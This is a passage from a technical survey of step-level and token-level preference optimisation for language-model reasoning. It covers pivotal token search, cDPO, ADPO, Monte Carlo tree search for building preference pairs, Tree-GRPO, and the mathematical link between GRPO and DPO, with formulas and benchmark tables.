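Xu and colleagues call Step-DPO's gains minimal, but they are close to the 1.0 and 1.2 points that Lai and colleagues reported for Qwen2-7B and DeepSeekMath-7B. For the other two models, Xu and colleagues used the public Step-DPO dataset, which contains steps written by different models.

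DPO's collapse is harder to accept as a fair baseline. Lai and colleagues got 55.0% with DPO on Qwen2-7B, not 20.0%. When Lu and colleagues trained MetaMath-Mistral-7B with DPO, its GSM8K score rose from 77.7% to 81.0%, whereas it fell to 70.7% in the tests by Xu and colleagues. Lu and colleagues used a learning rate of 10⁻⁷ and a β of 0.5 for this model, while Xu and colleagues report 5 × 10⁻⁷ and 0.05 for their preference training, which lets a model drift much further from its starting point. Step-level training may tolerate such settings better, but whole-solution DPO can work on these models.

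### Pivotal token search

Phi-4 Technical Report describes pivotal token search, a method for building preference pairs from single tokens. The search estimates the chance of success at a point in a solution by sampling completions from there and checking their answers. If the chance changes by more than a threshold between the start and end of a stretch of text, the search splits the stretch and examines each part. It stops when the change is small or only one token remains. If it reaches a single token, the text before that token becomes the prompt for a preference pair, in which the chosen answer is a token that raises the chance of success and the rejected answer is one that lowers it. The ordinary DPO loss is then applied to these one-token answers.

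If the chance is 0.5 at the start, 0.5 halfway through and 1 at the end, the search splits only the second half. It would therefore miss two large changes in the first half that cancel each other out.

The estimates need many samples. With eight completions at each point and a true chance near 0.5, the difference between two estimates has a standard error of 0.25, so a jump of 0.2 could easily be noise. With 100 completions, the standard error is 0.07. The report's illustration, which marks jumps of at least 0.2, uses 529 completions after every token.

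Pivotal tokens are often not mistakes. In one example, the model can either cross-multiply an equation or multiply both sides by each denominator in turn. Both are valid, but it succeeds more often when it cross-multiplies. The method therefore steers a model towards approaches it handles well, which a judge looking only for errors would not do. The developers used only questions that the model solved between 20% and 80% of the time, since very easy and very hard questions rarely have pivotal tokens.

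The first round of DPO used about 250,000 pairs, including 77,000 for mathematics, 133,000 for multiple-choice questions and 38,000 for code. A second round used about 850,000 pairs of whole answers, mostly ranked by GPT-4o. The table gives the results, in percent, for each round alone and for both together.

| | SFT | Token pairs only | Whole-answer pairs only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 77.1 | 80.5 | 77.6 | 80.4 |
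| GPQA | 47.3 | 53.6 | 52.4 | 56.1 |
| HumanEval | 79.5 | 81.6 | 81.5 | 82.6 |
| Arena-Hard | 56.7 | 66.5 | 69.8 | 75.4 |

Token pairs did better on mathematics, and whole-answer pairs did better on chat. But the two rounds also used different questions and different sources of labels, so the three-point difference on MATH may not come from the token pairs alone. Likelihood displacement can still occur with single-token pairs, since Razin and colleagues found it with one-token answers.

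### Token weights and Autoregressive DPO

*Critical Tokens Matter* (2024) finds harmful tokens without sampling completions from every point. The method, cDPO, trains one copy of a model on correct solutions and another on incorrect ones. A token in a rejected solution gets a low score $s_t$ if the copy trained on incorrect solutions finds it much more likely than the other copy does. The loss multiplies that token's log-ratio by $1 - s_t$, so suspicious tokens count for more:

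$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cDPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[ \log \sigma\left( \hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \beta \sum_t (1-s_t) \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{l,t} \mid x, y_{l,<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{l,t} \mid x, y_{l,<t})} \right) \right]$$

The chosen solution keeps its ordinary implicit reward. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* criticises the method for relying on a learned proxy for the probability of success, and notes that it was difficult to apply to chosen solutions. A token can also be typical of incorrect solutions without causing the error.

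*Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) selects tokens by the implicit rewards of a small model trained with DPO. The policy then trains on the 30% of tokens with the highest rewards in chosen answers and the 30% with the lowest rewards in rejected answers. This takes little compute, but any errors in the rewards carry over to the selection. *Many of Your DPOs are Secretly One* (2025) derives several such token-weighted losses from a single framework, which suggests that the losses differ mainly in how they weight tokens.

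Oi, Ukai and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization*, changed the loss without adding any labels. Their method, ADPO, applies the Bradley–Terry model to each position in the two answers and multiplies the results, which moves the sum outside the logarithm:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ADPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[ \sum_i \log \sigma\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{w,i} \mid x, y_{w,<i})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{w,i} \mid x, y_{w,<i})} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{l,i} \mid x, y_{l,<i})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{l,i} \mid x, y_{l,<i})} \right) \right]$$

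Suppose an answer has two positions with margins of 2 and −1. DPO adds the margins to get 1 and gives both positions a gradient weight of 0.27. ADPO gives the first a weight of 0.12 and the second 0.73, so a large margin at one position doesn't reduce the weight on a badly separated one.

However, this doesn't identify the wrong step. Once the two answers diverge, position 50 in one has no particular relation to position 50 in the other, and the loss still lowers the probability of a correct step in the rejected answer. Oi and colleagues mainly used a version that divides each answer into 256 parts, so that answers of different lengths line up proportionally.

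They trained four models on GSM8K. The table gives accuracy in percent, and the last column combines both methods.

| | DPO | ADPO | cDPO | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, GSM8K | 64.4 | 68.1 | 67.9 | 68.8 |
| Llama-3-8B, MATH500 | 18.0 | 21.0 | 16.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemma-3-12B, GSM8K | 77.0 | 78.3 | 77.2 | 78.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B, MATH500 | 39.8 | 41.2 | 38.6 | 40.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 87.0 | 88.1 | 91.0 | 91.7 |
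| Qwen3-8B, MATH500 | 53.8 | 55.4 | 56.8 | 57.2 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B, GSM8K | 67.8 | 70.0 | 72.9 | 73.5 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B, MATH500 | 32.0 | 33.4 | 33.4 | 35.4 |

ADPO beat DPO in every comparison, and training took at most 5.7% longer. During training, ADPO raised the probability of chosen solutions and lowered that of rejected ones. cDPO helped more on GSM8K for two of the models but lowered two of the MATH500 scores. Gemma's MATH500 answers were on average about 2.5 times as long with ADPO as with DPO, so part of its 1.4-point gain there may come from writing more.

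### Very long reasoning with self-correction

The case for penalising the first wrong step is weaker when a model can notice and correct its mistakes. A wrong calculation that the model reliably corrects 500 tokens later does little harm. In Step-DPO, the prompt should contain only correct steps, so the pairs don't teach the model to recover from a mistake. Lu and colleagues also removed correct solutions containing words such as "error" or "apologies", which would exclude many successful corrections.

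Measuring how much a step changes the chance of success handles this better. *GPO* (2025) considers preferences between steps that are determined by each step's advantage over the reference model's average continuation. It proves that DPO on such pairs has the same optimum as imitating the reference model's steps, each weighted by $e^{A/\beta}$, where $A$ is the step's advantage. With β = 0.1, a step that raises the chance of success by 0.3 gets a weight of about 20, and one that lowers it by 0.3 gets about 0.05. A mistake that the model always repairs has an advantage near zero, so its weight is near 1.

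Such measurements take a lot of compute on long chains. Halving a 20,000-token solution until one token remains takes about 14 splits. With 16 completions per split, averaging 10,000 tokens each, the search for one pivotal token would generate over two million tokens.

Using a language model as the judge would need fewer resources. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes work that used such a judge to score steps in long chains of thought, then applied step-wise DPO. But the judge would have to distinguish harmful mistakes from those the model later corrects. *GPO*'s version of DPO, which concentrates on critical steps, scored 1 to 7 points higher than ordinary DPO in seven comparisons. These results favour training on critical steps, but they don't show whether the advantage persists as chains grow to tens of thousands of tokens.

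## Tree search as a source of preference pairs

Math-Shepherd and pivotal token search sample many completions from one point in a solution and use them only to judge that point. In a tree search, several solutions share their first steps, and the outcome of each solution is evidence about every step on its path. Each branch point also provides alternative next steps from the same partial solution, which step-level DPO needs.

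The usual algorithm is Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), best known from AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess, shogi and Go. *Monte Carlo Tree Search Boosts Reasoning via Iterative Preference Learning* (Xie, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) combined it with DPO. In each round, the current model searches for solutions to a batch of problems, a program turns the search trees into preference pairs, and DPO updates the model for the next round.

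### How the search works

Each node of the tree is a partial solution, and each branch adds one reasoning step of at most 64 tokens. The search starts at the problem and moves down the tree. At a partial solution $s$, it picks the step $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c\, p(a \mid s)\, \frac{\sqrt{N_s}}{1 + N_a}$$

This is the PUCT rule ("predictor plus upper confidence bounds applied to trees"). $Q$ is the current estimate of the step's worth, $N_s$ and $N_a$ count visits to the partial solution and to the step, and $p$ is the policy's probability for the step, adjusted for the step's length. The second term is a bonus for likely steps that the search has rarely tried, and $c$ sets the size of the bonus.

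Suppose a partial solution has had 15 visits and has three possible next steps. Step A has a $Q$ of 0.8 from 12 visits, step B has a $Q$ of −0.4 from 3 visits, and step C has no visits and a $Q$ of 0. If the policy gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 and $c$ = 1, the rule scores A at 0.95, B at −0.21 and C at 1.16, so the search tries C. After that visit, C's bonus falls to 0.6, and the search returns to A unless the visit gave C a fairly high $Q$.

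When the search reaches a node without branches, the model writes several candidates for the next step. For mathematics, Xie and colleagues sampled five candidates for the first step and three for each later one, down to a depth of four. Every state gets a score $R(s) = O(s) + C(s)$. The outcome $O$ is 1 for a correct final answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for an unfinished solution. The self-evaluation $C$ is the probability that the model answers "correct" when asked whether the solution is heading in the right direction. The reward $r(s,a)$ for a step is the resulting change in $R$.

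Once the search reaches the end of a solution, it passes the result back up the path:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \frac{\sum_a N_a\, Q(s,a)}{\sum_a N_a}$$

Here $s'$ is the partial solution after the step, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. The value of a partial solution is the average $Q$ of its next steps, weighted by visits. Before the visit to C, the node in the example has a value of (12 × 0.8 − 3 × 0.4)/15 = 0.56. If $\gamma$ = 1, the ratings of unfinished solutions largely cancel in these sums, much as the value terms did in the formula for token-level rewards, leaving the average score of the endings below each step.

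### From visit counts to the loss

At each depth, the program selects one parent node, favouring nodes with many visits and a wide spread of visits among their next steps. Of that node's next steps, the one with the highest $Q$ becomes the chosen answer and the one with the lowest $Q$ becomes the rejected answer, so a tree of depth four yields at most four pairs.

These labels are noisy, so Xie and colleagues used a version of DPO that allows for wrong labels. With $m$ as the implicit reward margin between the two steps, the loss is

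$$\mathcal{L} = -(1-\alpha)\log\sigma(m) - \alpha\log\sigma(-m), \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{N_w/N_l + 1}$$

where $N_w$ and $N_l$ are the visits to the chosen and rejected steps. For steps A and B, $\alpha$ = 1/(12/3 + 1) = 0.2, which treats the label as if it had a 20% chance of being wrong.

This loss is lowest when the margin equals the logarithm of the visit ratio, here log 4 = 1.39. Unlike plain DPO, it therefore has a finite target, as IPO does, which is higher for pairs that the search separated more clearly. But if the lower-valued step has had more visits than the higher-valued one, $\alpha$ exceeds 0.5 and training favours the step labelled as rejected. Xie and colleagues ran only five rounds of search per step, so many of the visit counts must have been small.

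### Results with and without the tree

Xie and colleagues started from a Mistral 7B model that they had fine-tuned on about 540,000 mathematical and coding problems. They used controls to separate the effect of the tree from that of the rest of the method. One control paired whole solutions from ordinary sampling, with the same kinds of scores and a comparable amount of compute. Another ran the search with only the initial model. The table gives accuracy in percent. CommonsenseQA tests everyday knowledge, and SciQ contains science questions that the training data did not cover.

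| | GSM8K | MATH | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 75.9 | 28.9 | 60.6 | 54.1 | 80.8 |
| Whole-solution pairs, online | 79.7 | 32.9 | 75.3 | 63.1 | 87.6 |
| Tree search, initial model only | 79.9 | 31.9 | 70.8 | 68.5 | 87.4 |
| Tree search, online | 80.7 | 32.2 | 76.4 | 74.8 | 88.5 |
| Tree search with reference solutions | 81.8 | 34.7 | – | – | – |

Tree search made little difference on mathematics. It scored one point higher than ordinary sampling on GSM8K (about 13 problems) and 0.7 points lower on MATH (about 35 problems). Adding the dataset's reference solutions to the search raised the MATH score by 2.5 points, to 34.7%, and the accuracy of the training signals from 81.2% to 97.9%, so better labels seem to have mattered more than the tree. The ordinary-sampling run did not use these solutions, so the 34.7% is not evidence of the value of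 search itself.

Tree search did better on multiple-choice questions, by only about one point on ARC-Challenge and SciQ but by 11.7 points on CommonsenseQA. However, a model that Xie and colleagues trained to answer CommonsenseQA questions without any reasoning scored 79.3%, higher than any of the others. They found that search tends to lengthen the reasoning, which can lead a model to a wrong answer on simple questions. Asked what increases in the atmosphere when rainforest disappears, the model trained with search correctly began with carbon dioxide, then argued that this would help plants grow, and finally answered "oxygen".

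Each problem took about two minutes to search, so one pass through all 24,000 mathematics problems would have taken about 30 days on a single A100 GPU, although the gains levelled off after roughly 30% of them. Using compute to answer questions instead of to train the model can give higher accuracy. On MATH, a majority vote over many solutions from the untrained model exceeded 35% accuracy, while single answers from the trained model stayed around 32%. On SciQ, however, voting levelled off at about 84%, well below the trained model.

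### How much depends on the known answer

Xie and colleagues describe the model as both policy and critic, but the prompt for self-evaluation includes the correct answer as an example. They tested how well the ratings separate correct from incorrect solutions when the prompt leaves out that answer. Their measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a correct solution gets a higher rating than an incorrect one, so guessing gives 50%.

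| | GSM8K | MATH | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC with the known answer | 74.7 | 76.6 | 65.2 |
| AUC without it | 62.0 | 48.1 | 55.8 |

Without the answer, the ratings were no better than guessing on MATH and only slightly better on ARC-Challenge. Self-evaluation also added little to the search. Before any training, a search guided by outcomes alone found correct answers to 84.4% of GSM8K problems and 82.5% of ARC-Challenge questions, and adding self-evaluation raised these figures to 85.8% and 83.0%. Most of the guidance therefore came from checking final answers, which works just as well with ordinary sampling.

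### The theorems on online sampling

Xie and colleagues also give two theorems on why the model should search afresh in every round. They consider one prompt with a single best answer and $n$ worse ones. Suppose the pairs come from a fixed distribution that gives some bad answer a probability of at most ε, while the policy under training gives it at least $c$. Then, with probability at least $1 - 2\epsilon M$, some policy has zero loss on the data from $M$ rounds but gives the best answer a probability of at most $1 - c$. With ε = 0.001, $M$ = 100 and $c$ = 0.6, there is at least an 80% chance that such a policy exists. As with policy B in the earlier example, this is possible because an answer that never appears in a pair never loses probability.

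In the second theorem, the latest policy supplies the pairs, and training gives the best answer a probability of 1 after more than $n + 1$ rounds. The proof assumes that each round drives the DPO loss to exactly zero. Each rejected answer's probability then becomes zero and stays there, so each round eliminates at least one bad answer. Real training never reaches zero loss, and a reasoning problem has far too many bad solutions to eliminate one by one. Neither theorem involves a tree, so both support fresh data from ordinary sampling as much as fresh data from tree search.

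Online accuracy on ARC-Challenge rose and fell in cycles. Xie and colleagues explain this with three answers of decreasing quality. One round compares the best answer with the middle one and makes the middle one slightly less likely. The next round compares the middle answer with the worst and makes the middle one more likely again. The cycle can continue indefinitely if each round changes the policy only a little, so they recommend several optimisation steps per round. However, more steps on the same pairs increase the risk of likelihood displacement, and Lanchantin and colleagues got good results when they refreshed the data after every update.

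### Chain of Preference Optimization: search without known answers

In *Chain of Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2024) built preference pairs from a simpler kind of search called tree-of-thought, in which the model writes several candidates for the next step, rates them and continues only from the best. They sampled ten candidates at each point and kept five. To rate a candidate, the model wrote a short justification and a verdict of "likely" (10 points) or "impossible" (1 point), and they averaged the points over repeated attempts. The process did not use known answers.

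Every step on a path that the search finally selected became a chosen answer. Its siblings outside the selected paths became rejected answers, even if they had higher ratings at the time. Restricting the rejected answers to lower-rated siblings made little difference, which suggests that where a path led mattered more than the rating of any one step.

The table gives average accuracy in percent over seven datasets of question answering, fact checking and simple arithmetic.

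| | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search when answering | 39.1 | 45.8 | 47.8 |
| SFT on the selected paths | 38.3 | 43.1 | 45.8 |
| DPO on pairs of steps | 40.9 | 45.2 | 49.1 |

The trained models matched the search on average and answered 57.5 times faster, because they wrote a single chain of thought. SFT on the selected paths did worse on all three models, so the rejected steps contributed. But Zhang and colleagues chose tasks on which tree-of-thought search already improved accuracy, so the models' ratings were useful from the start. The ratings that Xie and colleagues tested without known answers would have been much less useful on MATH.

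They also paired whole paths from the same trees. On Bamboogle, a set of questions that require several facts, this lowered accuracy by a relative 4.6% and did worse than SFT. They attribute this to the shared beginnings of the paths, whose gradients cancel. But only 28% of the average path was shared, so the other 72% still had a training signal. A more likely cause may be that the loss also lowered the probability of sound later steps in rejected paths. Bamboogle has 125 questions, too few to settle the matter.

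These comparisons show that a model can learn from the results of tree search, but not whether tree search was necessary, because none of them includes pairs from ordinary sampling.

### Ranked lists and a value model

A search produces more than a best and a worst step, and DPO ignores everything in between. Tree preference optimisation, which *TPO* (2024) introduced, trains on the whole list. (It shares its abbreviation with the unrelated loss of Jian and Yang.) For answers with scores $v_1$ to $v_N$, the loss adds a DPO-like term for every pair in the list:

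$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[ \sum_{v_i > v_j} \lambda_{ij} \log \sigma\big( \hat r_\theta(x,y_i) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_j) \big) \Big]$$

Four answers give six such terms, one for each pair. The weights $\lambda_{ij}$, which come from research on ranking search results, give more importance to pairs whose order matters more. With two answers and no weights, the loss is ordinary DPO. The method also adjusts the rewards of individual steps. The scores come from human raters or a reward model, so the method avoids a reward model only if people do the rating.

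Chen, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Step-level Value Preference Optimization for Mathematical Reasoning*, brought back the value model that DPO had made unnecessary. They built trees with PUCT, scored finished solutions 1 or −1 by checking the answer, and paired next steps according to their $Q$-values. Their value model is one extra output layer on top of the policy, which predicts a number between −1 and 1 from a partial solution. It first learns to predict the $Q$-values from the search, while the policy goes through SFT. The two then train together with the loss

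$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(m) + \max(0,\, \gamma - d) + (m - d)^2$$

where $m$ is the implicit reward margin between the two steps, $d$ is the difference between their predicted values and $\gamma$ is now a target for that difference. The first term is DPO's. The second trains the value model to rank the chosen step higher, and the third pulls the policy's margin towards the value difference. Training treats $d$ as fixed in the last term, so that term changes only the policy's margin.

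If $d$ = 0.8, the sum of the terms that depend on $m$ is lowest at a margin of about 0.94, whereas DPO alone would keep widening the margin. The value difference cannot exceed 2, so this loss also sets a finite target. How much it restrains the policy depends on β. With β = 0.1, a margin of 2 still lets the ratio between the two steps' probabilities change by a factor of e²⁰.

Chen and colleagues trained DeepSeekMath-Base-7B on trees for 15,000 problems and compared it with DeepSeek's instruction-tuned version of the model. Their model scored 2.0 points lower on GSM8K but 2.1 points higher on MATH and 16.2 points higher on OCWCourses, a set of harder university-level problems. The researchers attribute this pattern to the number of reasoning steps each dataset requires. However, the two models differ in all their post-training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the trees.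 After training, the value model can also guide a beam search over steps, which takes less computation than MCTS.

### DeepSeek's difficulties and the return of branching

In its January 2025 report on R1, DeepSeek listed MCTS among its unsuccessful attempts. Its researchers had split answers into smaller parts, searched over them with the help of a value model, and trained both the policy and the value model on the results. Because text has far more possible continuations than chess has moves, they had to limit how far each node could expand, which risked trapping the search among mediocre solutions. They also found it hard to train a good value model, which guided every step of the search. They concluded that search could improve a model's answers when paired with a good value model, but that repeated self-improvement through search remained difficult.

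This doesn't contradict the gains Xie and colleagues found, because their trees were only three or four short steps deep and they checked against the known answer instead of using a learned value model. Researchers who have since returned to branching mostly still compare alternative steps, but with a simpler search.

In *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling*, Xiong, Payani and Fekri (2026) estimate the chance of success after each of two candidate steps without building a full tree. They look ahead with twisted sequential Monte Carlo, which extends several partial solutions in parallel and reweights them after each step. A pair enters the training data only if the logarithms of the two chances differ by more than 0.4. If each estimate were simply the share of eight continuations that succeed, six successes against four would just pass, and eight against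 six would fail. One success against none would also pass, so on very hard problems a single lucky continuation could create a pair.

The table gives average accuracy in percent on four benchmarks of mathematics, science and logic. Continuations during preference training were up to 8,192 tokens long.

| | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 Math 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, then DPO on whole solutions | 42.0 | 53.4 | 51.6 |
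| SFT, then DPO on steps | 47.8 | 60.3 | 59.1 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 48.4 | 59.9 | 60.0 |
| DPO on steps, with a separate planner | 54.2 | 66.2 | 66.1 |

Step pairs beat whole-solution pairs by 6 to 8 points and roughly matched GRPO. The final row adds a small module that plans each step before the main model writes it. Xiong and colleagues gave every method the same training problems, but it is unclear whether they matched the amount of generation. Their settings imply 64 look-ahead continuations per problem (four steps, two candidates and eight continuations each), whereas DPO and GRPO used four complete solutions. A small model wrote many of the continuations, which reduced the compute needed. Xiong and colleagues present the method as working without a process reward model, although its weights include a learned "survivability critic", which is a value model.

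Look-ahead has also been used for tasks without a checkable answer. In *Preference Tree Optimization*, Baruch, Butman and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 2 7B as a counsellor. GPT-3.5 played the patients and scored the conversations using questionnaires. Without look-ahead, the average score rose from 3.45 to 3.78 over four rounds of DPO, then fell to 3.57 by the seventh. Baruch and colleagues report that simulating five further turns before scoring a reply gave the highest and most stable scores. GPT-3.5 scored the training data and the final test, so part of the gain may be specific to how it scores.

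### Tree-GRPO and its link to step-level DPO

MCTS is rare in online reinforcement learning because each round of search depends on the one before, while language models generate text most efficiently in large parallel batches. *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ji, Ma and colleagues, 2025) therefore drops the guided search. Its method, Tree-GRPO, trains agents that answer questions using a search engine. Each node is a complete agent step, made up of a thought, a search query and the results.

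For each question, the model first writes $M$ complete attempts in parallel. The program then picks $N$ random nodes in each attempt, and the model continues from each node to a new ending. On average, such a branch takes half as much computation as a complete attempt. With $M$ = 2 and $N$ = 2, the model therefore produces six attempts with the computation needed for four complete ones.

Tree-GRPO compares each attempt's reward with the average in its own tree and with the average over all trees, divides each difference by the corresponding standard deviation, and adds the two results. Suppose one tree has rewards of 1, 1 and 0, and the other has three zeros. In the first tree, the two successful attempts get 0.71 + 1.41 = 2.12 and the failed one gets −1.41 − 0.71 = −2.12. The attempts in the second tree get −0.71 each. The within-tree terms add up to zero, so they roughly cancel for a step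 that all the tree's attempts share. They affect the steps after a branch, so a reward for the final answer alone can give different credit to different steps.

Ji and colleagues argue that this comparison within a tree is equivalent to step-level DPO. They assume that only two continuations are possible after a node, one that succeeds with probability $p$ and one that fails with probability $1 - p$. The gradient of the expected reward is then

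$$\nabla_\theta\, p = p(1-p)\big( \nabla_\theta \log p - \nabla_\theta \log (1-p) \big)$$

The bracket is the difference between the chosen and rejected gradients in DPO, so the two methods differ only in the weight that multiplies it. In the derivation, which leaves out the reference model, DPO's weight is $1 - p$ when β = 1. When the probability of success is 0.9, the weights are similar, at 0.09 for GRPO and 0.1 for DPO. When it is 0.1, GRPO's weight is still 0.09 but DPO's is 0.9, so DPO puts far more weight than GRPO on steps from which the model usually fails.

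The result is correct but weaker than it sounds, because it assumes only two possible continuations. That makes $p$ the only quantity that can change, so the gradient of any objective that rewards success has this form. The assumption also rules out likelihood displacement, because lowering the probability of the failing continuation must raise that of the successful one. Real partial solutions have many possible continuations, so the two methods can shift probability to different ones.

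### Search against plain sampling at equal cost

Ji and colleagues provide the clearest comparison at equal sampling budgets. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B using either separate attempts or trees, at four budgets measured in complete attempts per question. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers. Where they tried several tree shapes, it shows the one that did best on questions requiring several documents.

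| Budget | Several documents, separate | Several documents, tree | One document, separate | One document, tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14.9 | 31.6 | 46.5 | 49.7 |
| 4 | 31.8 | 36.8 | 48.1 | 50.0 |
| 8 | 31.4 | 36.4 | 50.0 | 50.4 |
| 16 | 33.9 | 37.3 | 51.2 | 51.2 |

On questions that require several documents, trees with a budget of 4 beat separate attempts with a budget of 16. On questions that one document can answer, where an attempt typically has only two steps, the advantage disappeared as the budget grew. The advantage was also smaller for some larger models. At 7 billion parameters, Tree-GRPO scored 37.8% on the harder questions, compared with 36.4% for GRPO.

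At a budget of 4, comparing attempts only across all trees gave 33.8%, two points better than separate attempts, because the same budget produced more attempts. Adding the comparison within each tree gave the remaining three points. Comparing only within each tree made training collapse, because three attempts per tree are too few for a reliable average, but training was stable with seven.

If branches start at random points, a tree always yields fewer than twice as many attempts as separate sampling for the same compute, however many branches it has. Adding branches also makes the attempts more alike. Two trees with eleven extra branches each scored 35.3%, compared with 37.3% for four trees with five each, using similar compute. When branches could start at any token instead of only between agent steps, the score fell to 22.2%, well below that of separate attempts.

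Branching therefore looks worthwhile for agents whose attempts consist of a few distinct, resource-intensive steps, especially when only a handful of attempts are possible. The case is weaker for mathematics, where Xie and colleagues found that ordinary sampling did about as well as MCTS at similar compute on a model with extensive mathematical fine-tuning. Ordinary sampling also runs in parallel and relies less on intermediate estimates, which can steer a search towards bad steps when they are wrong. For long chains of thought, the evidence from Xiong and colleagues favours step pairs over whole-solution pairs, but they did not equalise the compute used to generate them. A fair test would use the same model and let both methods generate the same number of tokens.

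## The relation to group-based reinforcement learning, and what each method costs

Ji and colleagues linked GRPO to step-level DPO by assuming that only two continuations are possible. For whole answers that a checker marks right or wrong, a similar link holds without this assumption. This link helps explain why online DPO and GRPO reached about the same accuracy in tests by Lanchantin and colleagues. It also raises the question of how many answers per problem reinforcement learning needs, which largely determines how much compute it uses.

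### The GRPO objective

For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of $G$ answers from $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$, the policy as it was when it wrote the batch. Each answer gets a reward $r_i$, which GRPO converts into an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

If one answer in four is correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each incorrect one has −0.58. If all the answers are correct or all are incorrect, every advantage is zero. Every token in an answer has the same advantage, and GRPO maximises

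$$\mathbb{E}\left[ \frac{1}{G} \sum_{i=1}^{G} \frac{1}{|y_i|} \sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|} \min\big( \rho_{i,t} A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t}, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i \big) \right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $\rho_{i,t}$ is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$. The clip function replaces ratios outside the range from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$ with the nearest limit.

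### One correct and one incorrect answer

In a group of two with one correct answer, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1 and −1. All ratios equal 1 before the first update on a batch. Without the KL penalty, the gradient of the objective is then

$$\frac{1}{2} \left( \frac{1}{|y_w|} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{1}{|y_l|} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) \right)$$

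GRPO therefore pushes the correct answer's log-probability up and the incorrect one's down, as DPO does. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *It Takes Two*, conclude that GRPO is in effect an online form of DPO. The result on gradient entanglement also applies to GRPO, so a GRPO step can make a correct answer less likely.

Larger groups follow the same pattern. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that if $k$ of the $G$ answers are correct, the update, leaving out length normalisation, is

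$$\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G} \big( \bar g_w - \bar g_l \big)$$

where $\bar g_w$ and $\bar g_l$ are the average gradients of the correct and incorrect answers' log-probabilities. The factor in front is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. For eight answers, it is 0.5 if four are correct and 0.33 if only one is.

*When Right Meets Wrong* (Li, Lan and Qi, 2026) writes the GRPO objective as a sum over every pair of a correct and an incorrect answer in the group. A group of eight with four correct answers has 16 such pairs, each with a weight of 0.031, while a group with only one correct or only one incorrect answer has seven, each with a weight of 0.047. GRPO therefore already compares every pair that DPO could use from the same group.

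*Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) states the general theorem that, without clipping, the GRPO and DPO gradients are both sums over such pairs and differ only in their positive weights. But the weights can determine whether a parameter rises or falls. Suppose one pair pushes a parameter up by 1 and another pushes it down by 1. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 raise the parameter, and swapping them lowers it.

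### Where the two methods differ

DPO gives less weight to pairs that the policy already separates well. GRPO has no such weighting, so a mixed group of two, with one correct and one incorrect response, always has advantages of +1 and −1. Its training signal weakens only when mixed groups become rare because the model has learned to solve the problem.

DPO's loss measures the margin relative to the reference model, whereas GRPO uses the reference model only in the KL penalty, which developers often set to zero. Online DPO removes much of this difference if it updates the reference model at every step, as Lanchantin and colleagues did on mathematics. Every margin is then zero at the start of a step, so every pair has a weight of 0.5. If each batch is used for only one update, the result is GRPO with groups of two, apart from a constant factor and the division by length. This makes the similar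 accuracy of the two methods less surprising.

Clipping limits how far GRPO pushes a token's probability on any one batch. With $\varepsilon$ = 0.2, a token that started at probability 0.5 gets no further push upward once it reaches 0.6 in a correct answer, or downward once it falls to 0.4 in an incorrect one. The limit is not strict, because clipping only removes the incentive to go further, as Lian (2025) notes in *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*. Updates aimed at other tokens can still move the probability past the limit. DPO has no clipping and can keep lowering the probability of a stored incorrect answer over many passes.

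The original GRPO objective also divides each answer's contribution by its length, whereas DPO sums over tokens. If a group consists of a correct solution of 2,000 tokens and an incorrect one of 8,000, each token in the correct solution has four times the weight of a token in the incorrect one. GRPO therefore penalises long incorrect answers only weakly. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) notes that common software libraries now divide by the total number of tokens in the group instead, which gives tokens in long and short answers equal weight, as in DPO.

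### Training with groups of two

Researchers usually justify large groups on the grounds that averaging more rewards gives a better baseline. Wu and colleagues argue that the group matters mainly because it contains correct and incorrect answers to the same problem. Subtracting the gradient for an incorrect answer from the gradient for a correct one removes much of the noise they share. If the correlation between the two gradients is 0.8, subtracting the best multiple of one from the other leaves 36% of the variance.

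To test this, Wu and colleagues compared groups of 2 and 16. The table shows training time in hours and average accuracy in percent over five mathematics benchmarks, with 32 attempts per problem. DAPO-Math is a set of competition problems, and they used a sample of it about the size of MATH's training set.

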